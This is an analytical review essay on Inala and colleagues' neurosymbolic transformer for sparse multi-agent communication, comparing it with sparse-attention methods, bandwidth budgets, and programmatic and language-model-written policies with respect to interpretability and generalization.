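Reviewer 3's other objections mostly stand. The reviewer noted that neither theory nor experiment showed that the method would work beyond collaborative navigation, and suggested testing it on capture the flag. Inala and colleagues replied that unlabeled-goals is "not just a navigation task," because the agents also have to solve an assignment problem. It does include that problem, but the agents are still points moving on a plane toward fixed targets, with no opponents, and the appendices contain no theoretical guarantee. The reviewer also asked for a task that requires every agent to communicate with every other. Inala and colleagues expected the method to discover full communication if it had enough rules, but the paper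 includes no such task, and the search never used more than five rules.

The meta-review, which explains the decision to accept the paper, concludes that the response addressed the reviewers' concerns "at least in parts." Its remaining caveat is the narrow range of problems.

### Can gradient descent learn a sparse graph?

Inala and colleagues write in their abstract that "we cannot solve this problem by training neural networks using gradient descent." Other researchers have used gradient descent to learn sparse communication, so the claim holds only if "this problem" is defined fairly narrowly.

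Earlier in 2020, in *Scaling Up Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Systems*, Sun, Shen and How replaced softmax with a function that can produce weights of exactly zero. Their function builds on sparsemax, which finds the closest set of non-negative weights that sum to one. For scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1, softmax gives weights of about 0.45, 0.37 and 0.18, while sparsemax gives 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The first two sparsemax weights still change smoothly with their scores, so gradient descent can adjust those scores. Sun and colleagues added a small network that adjusts how sparse the weights are in each situation. With 30 agents on a task much like unlabeled-goals, their method earned more reward than dense attention.

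Sun and colleagues placed no limit on any agent's load. On a task where 20 agents split into two teams, the learned graph looked like a star within each team, with one "leader" linked to all the others. Sun and colleagues call this efficient because a star connects a team with the fewest possible links. But it also gives the leader the most links possible, which is nine in a team of ten. Their agents also compute the weight of each link from both agents' encoded states, so the receiver needs some information from a teammate before it can find out that the weight is zero.

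*Communication Learning in Multi-Agent Systems from Graph Modeling Perspective* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) introduces CommFormer, which comes closer to a fixed communication budget. CommFormer learns a score for every possible link and keeps the $k$ highest-scoring links for each agent. To train through this all-or-nothing choice, it adds random noise to the scores and uses a smooth approximation for the gradient. With 40% of the links, it had the same win rate as a fully connected version on ten of 14 scenarios from the video game StarCraft II, and its largest shortfall was 12.5 percentage points.

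CommFormer limits the total number of links and each agent's links in one direction, but any number of links can still converge on the same agent in the other direction. It also fixes the graph before the agents start running. An optional gate lets an agent ignore its links at some steps, but it can't create new ones. A fixed graph would suit a team with stable roles better than it would suit random-grid, where an agent's best partners depend on a goal that changes from run to run.

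Gradient descent can therefore learn sparse graphs, and the abstract's claim is too broad if it covers sparse communication in general. But neither method limits the total number of messages the busiest agent sends and receives, so neither refutes the narrower claim. A more direct test would train the teacher with a smooth penalty on the total attention each sender attracts, then cut the teacher's attention to the top $k$. Inala and colleagues did not include this comparison.

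### What counting messages leaves out

The communication penalty counts each message as one, however long it is, but a policy with fewer links may depend more on long messages.

Duan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Bandwidth-constrained Variational Message Encoding for Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, found this kind of dependence in StarCraft scenarios. They shrank the messages from 30% of the size of an agent's observation to 5%, in one method with a dense graph and one with a sparse graph. Both methods won less often, and the sparse method's win rate fell further, which they attribute to each link carrying more of the important information. Training the sparse method to encode its messages more selectively made up for the loss in one scenario, where it won 92% of games with the small messages, compared with 87% for the original method with messages six times as large. Inala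 and colleagues did not vary message size, so their results don't show how well their two-message policies would perform after the same reduction.

Canesse, Goupil and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Communication from Policy*, put the number of links and the size of messages into one budget:

$$\sigma \times k \times d \leq \beta.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the fraction of the team an agent sends messages to, $k$ is the number of rounds per time step, $d$ is how many numbers a message contains, and $\beta$ is the limit. In a team of ten, an agent that sends two messages of 40 numbers uses a budget of 8. Sending 8 numbers to everyone would use the same budget. Inala and colleagues compared their policy with full communication using the teacher's ordinary messages. Comparing it with a teacher that sends very short messages would also have been useful.

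Canesse and colleagues' own experiments support shortening messages rather than removing links. Their method sends small messages to the whole team but keeps the network that chooses actions at full size, and it still performed well as they reduced the communication budget. A version of CommFormer with half its links performed worse and less consistently than the dense version. They didn't test the sparse version on a traffic task because a fixed graph can't adapt to which cars meet at a junction. Inala and colleagues' synthesized rules don't have this weakness because agents use them to choose partners again at every step.

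The combined budget also ignores lost packets, delays, competition for the radio channel and the header that every packet carries, as Canesse and colleagues acknowledge. Counting headers would favor a sparse policy, because a few long messages need fewer headers than many short ones. The budget counts only what an agent transmits, so unlike the maximum degree, it would not show when an agent is flooded with incoming messages.

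## Reading the rules: what they reveal, and how they compare with other programmatic policies

Writing the communication policy as a program can reduce messages and also lets people read the policy. Inala and colleagues call their rules "much easier to interpret" than a transformer's soft attention weights. Several of these researchers had already turned neural policies into programs, but for single agents and for other reasons.

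### From one agent to a team

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, turned a trained network into a decision tree so that they could prove properties of the tree's behavior. Their algorithm, VIPER, lets the tree act, records what the network would have done in each situation the tree reaches, and trains a new tree on the enlarged data. The tree therefore learns from its own mistakes, unlike the rules in the 2020 paper, which the search scores only on the teacher's rollouts.

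VIPER also concentrates on situations where a mistake would be costly. It samples each state $s$ in proportion to

$$\tilde{\ell}(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s, a),$$

where $V(s)$ is the future reward if the network stays in control, and $Q(s,a)$ is the future reward if the agent takes action $a$ first and the network then takes over. When balancing a pole, for example, a state in which one wrong push would drop the pole gets a large weight.

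The trees played as well as the networks they imitated. They had fewer than 1,000 nodes, which is small for a solver but a lot for a person to read. For a toy version of the video game Pong, Bastani and colleagues set out to prove that the tree never loses. The ball's motion and the tree's decisions are both linear within each of a finite number of regions, so they could write the claim "a ball that starts in the top half returns there within 40 steps" as a formula made of linear inequalities. A solver searched for a starting position that would break the claim and found one. They fixed the problem by making the paddle slightly longer.

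Inala, Bastani, Solar-Lezama and Zenna Tavares aimed for generalization in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize* (2020). *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025) describes their policy as a state machine, with a fixed action in each mode and conditions for switching between modes. In one example, a car leaves a tight parking space by driving forward and left until it is too close to the car in front, then backing up to the right, and repeating this until it is clear. Because the program is a loop, it can in principle handle a tighter space by repeating the moves more times.

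VIPER's trees and the parking program each control a single agent, test that agent's own inputs, and serve as its whole policy. Inala and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they knew of no earlier programmatic policies for multi-agent planning. Their rules had to work on a list of agents, and the program is only part of the policy. It chooses each agent's communication partners, and neural networks do everything else.

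### The random-grid rules

In random-grid, where three groups each move to a neighboring box, the search found a program with one random rule and one deterministic rule. The random rule chooses among agents in the region toward the choosing agent's goal. Inala and colleagues draw this region for two situations with different goals, and it shifts with the goal. The deterministic rule favors a nearby agent.

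Inala and colleagues explain the random rule as "presumably to perform longer-term path planning" and the deterministic one as "presumably to avoid collisions." They are right to hedge, because the search optimizes a score and does not produce explanations for the rules it finds. The drawings show which agents the rules select, but not what the team gains from hearing those agents. Removing one rule at a time, retraining, and counting detours and collisions would test both explanations, but Inala and colleagues do not report such a test.

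Inala and colleagues print the program for the two crossing groups as a formula but show the random-grid program only as shaded maps. The random-grid formula may be harder to read. Every score and condition in the language uses a weighted sum of features, and the agent's position, its goal and its observation of a teammate each supply four features (two coordinates, a length and an angle). A single sum can therefore have 12 terms, and the optional products add more. The crossing program is easy to read because each of its sums uses only one feature. Most people would need a picture to see what a rule with 12 weights does, even though the rule would be just as exact.

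### What a reader can and cannot learn

Given a robot's state and observations, a reader can use the rules to work out by hand which agents it may hear from. This means finding the agent that the deterministic rule selects and listing the random rule's candidates with their probabilities. A reader can also estimate the communication load without a simulation. For instance, if ten agents each pick at random from the same ten candidates, the chance that they all pick the same one is one in a billion.

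Readers can't tell from the rules what the messages mean. Each message is a vector of numbers that a neural network produces. It probably contains information about the sender's goal, since other agents can't see that, but Inala and colleagues don't decode any messages. They list "better understanding what information is being communicated" as future work.

The rules also don't show why an agent moves as it does, because a neural network computes the movement. The weights of the selected messages come from neural networks too, so an agent might request two messages and give one of them almost no weight.

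These remaining weights are soft, and soft attention weights are doubtful explanations of a model's decisions. *In Transformer We Trust* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) reviews experiments on language tasks in which researchers replaced a model's attention weights with very different ones and got virtually the same output. If many sets of weights lead to the same decision, a large weight on one message is weak evidence that the message caused the decision.

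### What hard attention guarantees

A weight of exactly zero is different. With the program in place, agent $i$'s movement is

$$a^i = \pi^O\Big(s^i, \sum_{j \in S_i} \alpha^{P, j \to i}\, m^{j \to i}\Big),$$

where $S_i$ is the set of agents that the program selects and $\alpha^{P, j \to i}$ is the hard attention weight. If agent $j$ is not in $S_i$, its message does not appear in the formula. Replacing that message with any other vector would leave the movement exactly the same. This holds for every possible input and any setting of the network's weights, and nobody has to run an experiment to confirm it.

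The guarantee covers messages but not positions, because the rules use agent $i$'s observation of where $j$ is. If $j$ moves closer than the agent that the nearest-agent rule would have selected, the rule selects $j$ instead. If $j$ enters the region from which the random rule chooses, every other candidate becomes less likely to be picked.

Once the program has made its selection, however, the positions of the unselected agents stop mattering too. Dividing by the total weight of the selected agents cancels the softmax's original denominator, which leaves

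$$\alpha^{P, j \to i} = \frac{\exp\left(\langle q^i, k^{i,j} \rangle / \sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{l \in S_i} \exp\left(\langle q^i, k^{i,l} \rangle / \sqrt{d}\right)}.$$

This expression includes only selected agents, so within a single round an unselected agent can affect the movement only by changing who is selected.

The guarantee is narrower with two rounds of messages, as in unlabeled-goals, because an agent that $i$ selects in the second round can pass on what $j$ told it in the first. To rule out any influence from $j$'s messages, a reader has to check agent $i$'s own choices and trace every possible relay through both programs.

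### How strong is the case for interpretability?

Inala and colleagues did not test whether people understand the rules. Their published evidence is the program for the crossing groups, the random-grid drawings and their own reading of them. Reviewer 4 of the paper found the learned programs "reasonable," but only "anecdotally." A simple user study could show the program to some people and the teacher's attention weights to others, then ask both groups to predict whom an agent will contact in a new scene.

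The rules' simplicity helps a reader, though Reviewer 1 objected partly to it, calling the rules ad hoc and the word "program" misleading. The case for list operations is also stronger for readability than for performance, because a person would describe choosing a partner in much the same terms.

The paper contains no formal verification. The limit on incoming messages holds by design, but the limit on outgoing ones does not, because random choices could in principle all fall on the same agent. Proving that the robots never collide would be much harder than the proof for toy Pong, because it would have to cover the networks that write messages and choose movements, as well as every random choice the rules could make.

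*MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extends VIPER to teams and makes each agent's whole policy a decision tree. Each tree has a maximum depth of six, so an agent makes at most six comparisons before it acts. Training the trees separately does not reliably produce coordination, so MAVIPER grows them together. Before it adds a test to one agent's tree, it predicts how the other agents' finished trees would act. It then discards training situations in which too few agents would act correctly, since one agent's correct action may be worth little if its teammates get theirs wrong. In three simulated environments, the resulting trees coordinated better than separately trained ones.

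A reader can follow these trees' decisions through to the action, which nobody can do with a neurosymbolic transformer. But the trees select actions from each agent's own observations, so they do not have to select which other agents to hear from. Milani and colleagues also rely on the common view that small trees are interpretable.

### How MIT and Solar-Lezama describe the work

In the 2020 paper, Solar-Lezama and his co-authors found a program for choosing communication partners, while neural networks still controlled the movements of simulated points on a plane. The agents sent fewer messages but did not perform the tasks better than the teacher. According to MIT's profile of Solar-Lezama, he extracted a policy from the neural network in a "higher-level interpretable language," so that drones could complete their tasks more efficiently with little communication. That description is broader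 than what the paper did and would fit VIPER better, since VIPER's program replaced the network.

Inala separates the two parts more clearly in the thesis abstract, crediting the symbolic part with making the model interpretable and the neural part with handling complexity. Inala also calls the learned models "human-readable," which is true of a state machine but only partly true of a neurosymbolic transformer.

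In a podcast interview with MIT CSAIL Alliances, Solar-Lezama explained why he values code, though he was discussing program synthesis in general rather than this paper. He said that text can be slightly wrong and still be good enough, and that it is hard to establish the ground truth about it. With software, "you can run it. You can test it. You can analyze it." He added that code is also harder to generate because it tolerates fewer errors.

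The main advantage of the synthesized rules is that people can analyze them, as well as run and test them as they could a neural policy. The load estimate and the hard-attention guarantee are both examples of such analysis, and neither required knowing what the networks had learned.

### Do programs generalize better?

Researchers have also argued that programs generalize better than neural networks to situations unlike those in training. Inala's thesis makes this claim for neurosymbolic models, although the 2020 transformer paper reports no test of it. Rajabpour and colleagues reexamined the evidence from four earlier papers, including the one on state machines.

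In the parking test, the gap between the parked cars was 12.0 to 13.5 units during training and 11.0 to 12.0 units afterward. The researchers trained 30 state machines and 15 neural policies and tested each from 100 starting positions.

| Policy | Success in training gaps | Success in tighter gaps | Solved all 100 tighter starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| State machines | 26% | 16% | 2 of 30 |
| Neural policies | 86% | 18% | 0 of 15 |

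The state machines lost less of their performance in the tighter gaps, and the only policies that solved every start were state machines. But their performance was already low in the wider gaps, and the neural policies succeeded slightly more often even in the tighter ones. Rajabpour and colleagues conclude that neither kind of policy generalizes reliably on this task.

Their evidence that neural policies can generalize comes mainly from two other settings. In a car-racing simulator, they changed the reward so that the networks learned to drive more slowly. Of the networks that learned to complete a training track, at least 69% also finished each unfamiliar track, where earlier networks had crashed. In a grid world, they let a network see only the agent's last action and the cells around the agent. After training on grids no larger than 12 by 12, it got perfect scores on 100-by-100 grids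 in four of five tasks.

The programs' earlier advantage therefore came partly from using fewer inputs or driving more cautiously, both of which a network can also do. Programs may still have an advantage on tasks that need an algorithm. Rajabpour and colleagues had a language model repeatedly revise Python code for a sparse maze, and it produced breadth-first search, a standard method for finding shortest paths. The program solved mazes of any size, while a recurrent network failed on most of the small ones. But this was a single run, and breadth-first search assumes that the agent can jump between distant cells.

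### Policies written by language models

Language models can now write a whole policy as code, without the small programming language that Inala and colleagues designed for their search. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this to two-player competitive games. Its method builds up a collection of programs over 20 rounds. In each round, it plays the programs against one another and calculates an equilibrium, a mixture of the programs that none of them can beat on average. It then prompts Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a program that does well against this mixture, and adds the result to the collection.

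They compared three ways of getting the new program: accepting the model's first attempt, having it rewrite losing programs up to ten times, and using AlphaEvolve, a system that evolves many versions at once. They tested the final mixtures in rock-paper-scissors matches of 1,000 throws against 43 hand-written bots. The overall score is the average return against all the bots minus the loss to the most damaging one.

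| Player | Average return | Worst loss | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, first attempt | 130.2 | 66.7 | 63.5 |
| Code, rewritten | 159.8 | 37.7 | 122.1 |
| Code, AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | 25.2 | 25.4 |
| Neural policies trained the same way | −108.9 | 423.2 | −532.1 |
| Language model consulted at every throw | 193.2 | 67.2 | 126.0 |

The code did far better than the neural policies and nearly matched a language model that had to be run 1,000 times per match. An older and larger language model, also run at every throw, scored 155.2 in earlier work.

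Hennes and colleagues ask whether the programs are "demonstrably more interpretable" than networks, but they answer this by reading the code themselves. The best program combines 32 predictors of the opponent's next move, weights each one by the fifth power of its recent score, and models how the opponent might be predicting it. Its comments make it possible to follow, but reading it takes far more work than reading two rules about distance and direction. The games are purely competitive, so the results don't show whether a language model could write good rules for sharing information within a team.

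In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) studied cooperative games. They gave language models two hours to write, run and revise a policy, then paired it with policies from separate runs. No language model takes part in the game, and each player acts on its own observations and memory.

One of their games, Overcooked V2, includes a layout that resembles a small version of the 2020 problem. Only one player knows the recipe, and that player can press a button that shows it to the cook but deducts five points. One program written by GPT-6 Astra presses the button when a new batch is due or when the cook adds the wrong ingredient, and adjusts its timing to the cook's pace. On this layout, Astra's policies averaged 137 points with partners from other runs, compared with 46 for the best earlier method.

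A reader of this program can see when the player communicates, what the message means and why the player moves. But the meaning is clear partly because the game supplies it. The game also has only two players, so neither has to choose whom to hear from, and neither can be overloaded by many players listening to it at once.

The models whose policies coordinated best tended to write more complex code. Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged 316 lines, compared with 133 for the much weaker GPT-5.6 Luna. A standard measure of complexity, which roughly counts decision points, was about three times as high for Fable. Chirra and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to help them interpret the policies, so people may want help with long programs even when they can read each line.

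Code also did worse than neural networks at Hanabi, a card game in which players give one another limited hints. With partners from other runs, the best code policies scored about 21 points and the best neural policies about 24. Chirra and colleagues suspect that it is hard to write code that keeps track of what a long history of play implies. They therefore trained a neural policy to play well while also imitating the code's moves, whereas in the 2020 paper a program learned from a network. This raised the score to about 24, but the final policy is again a network that people can't read.
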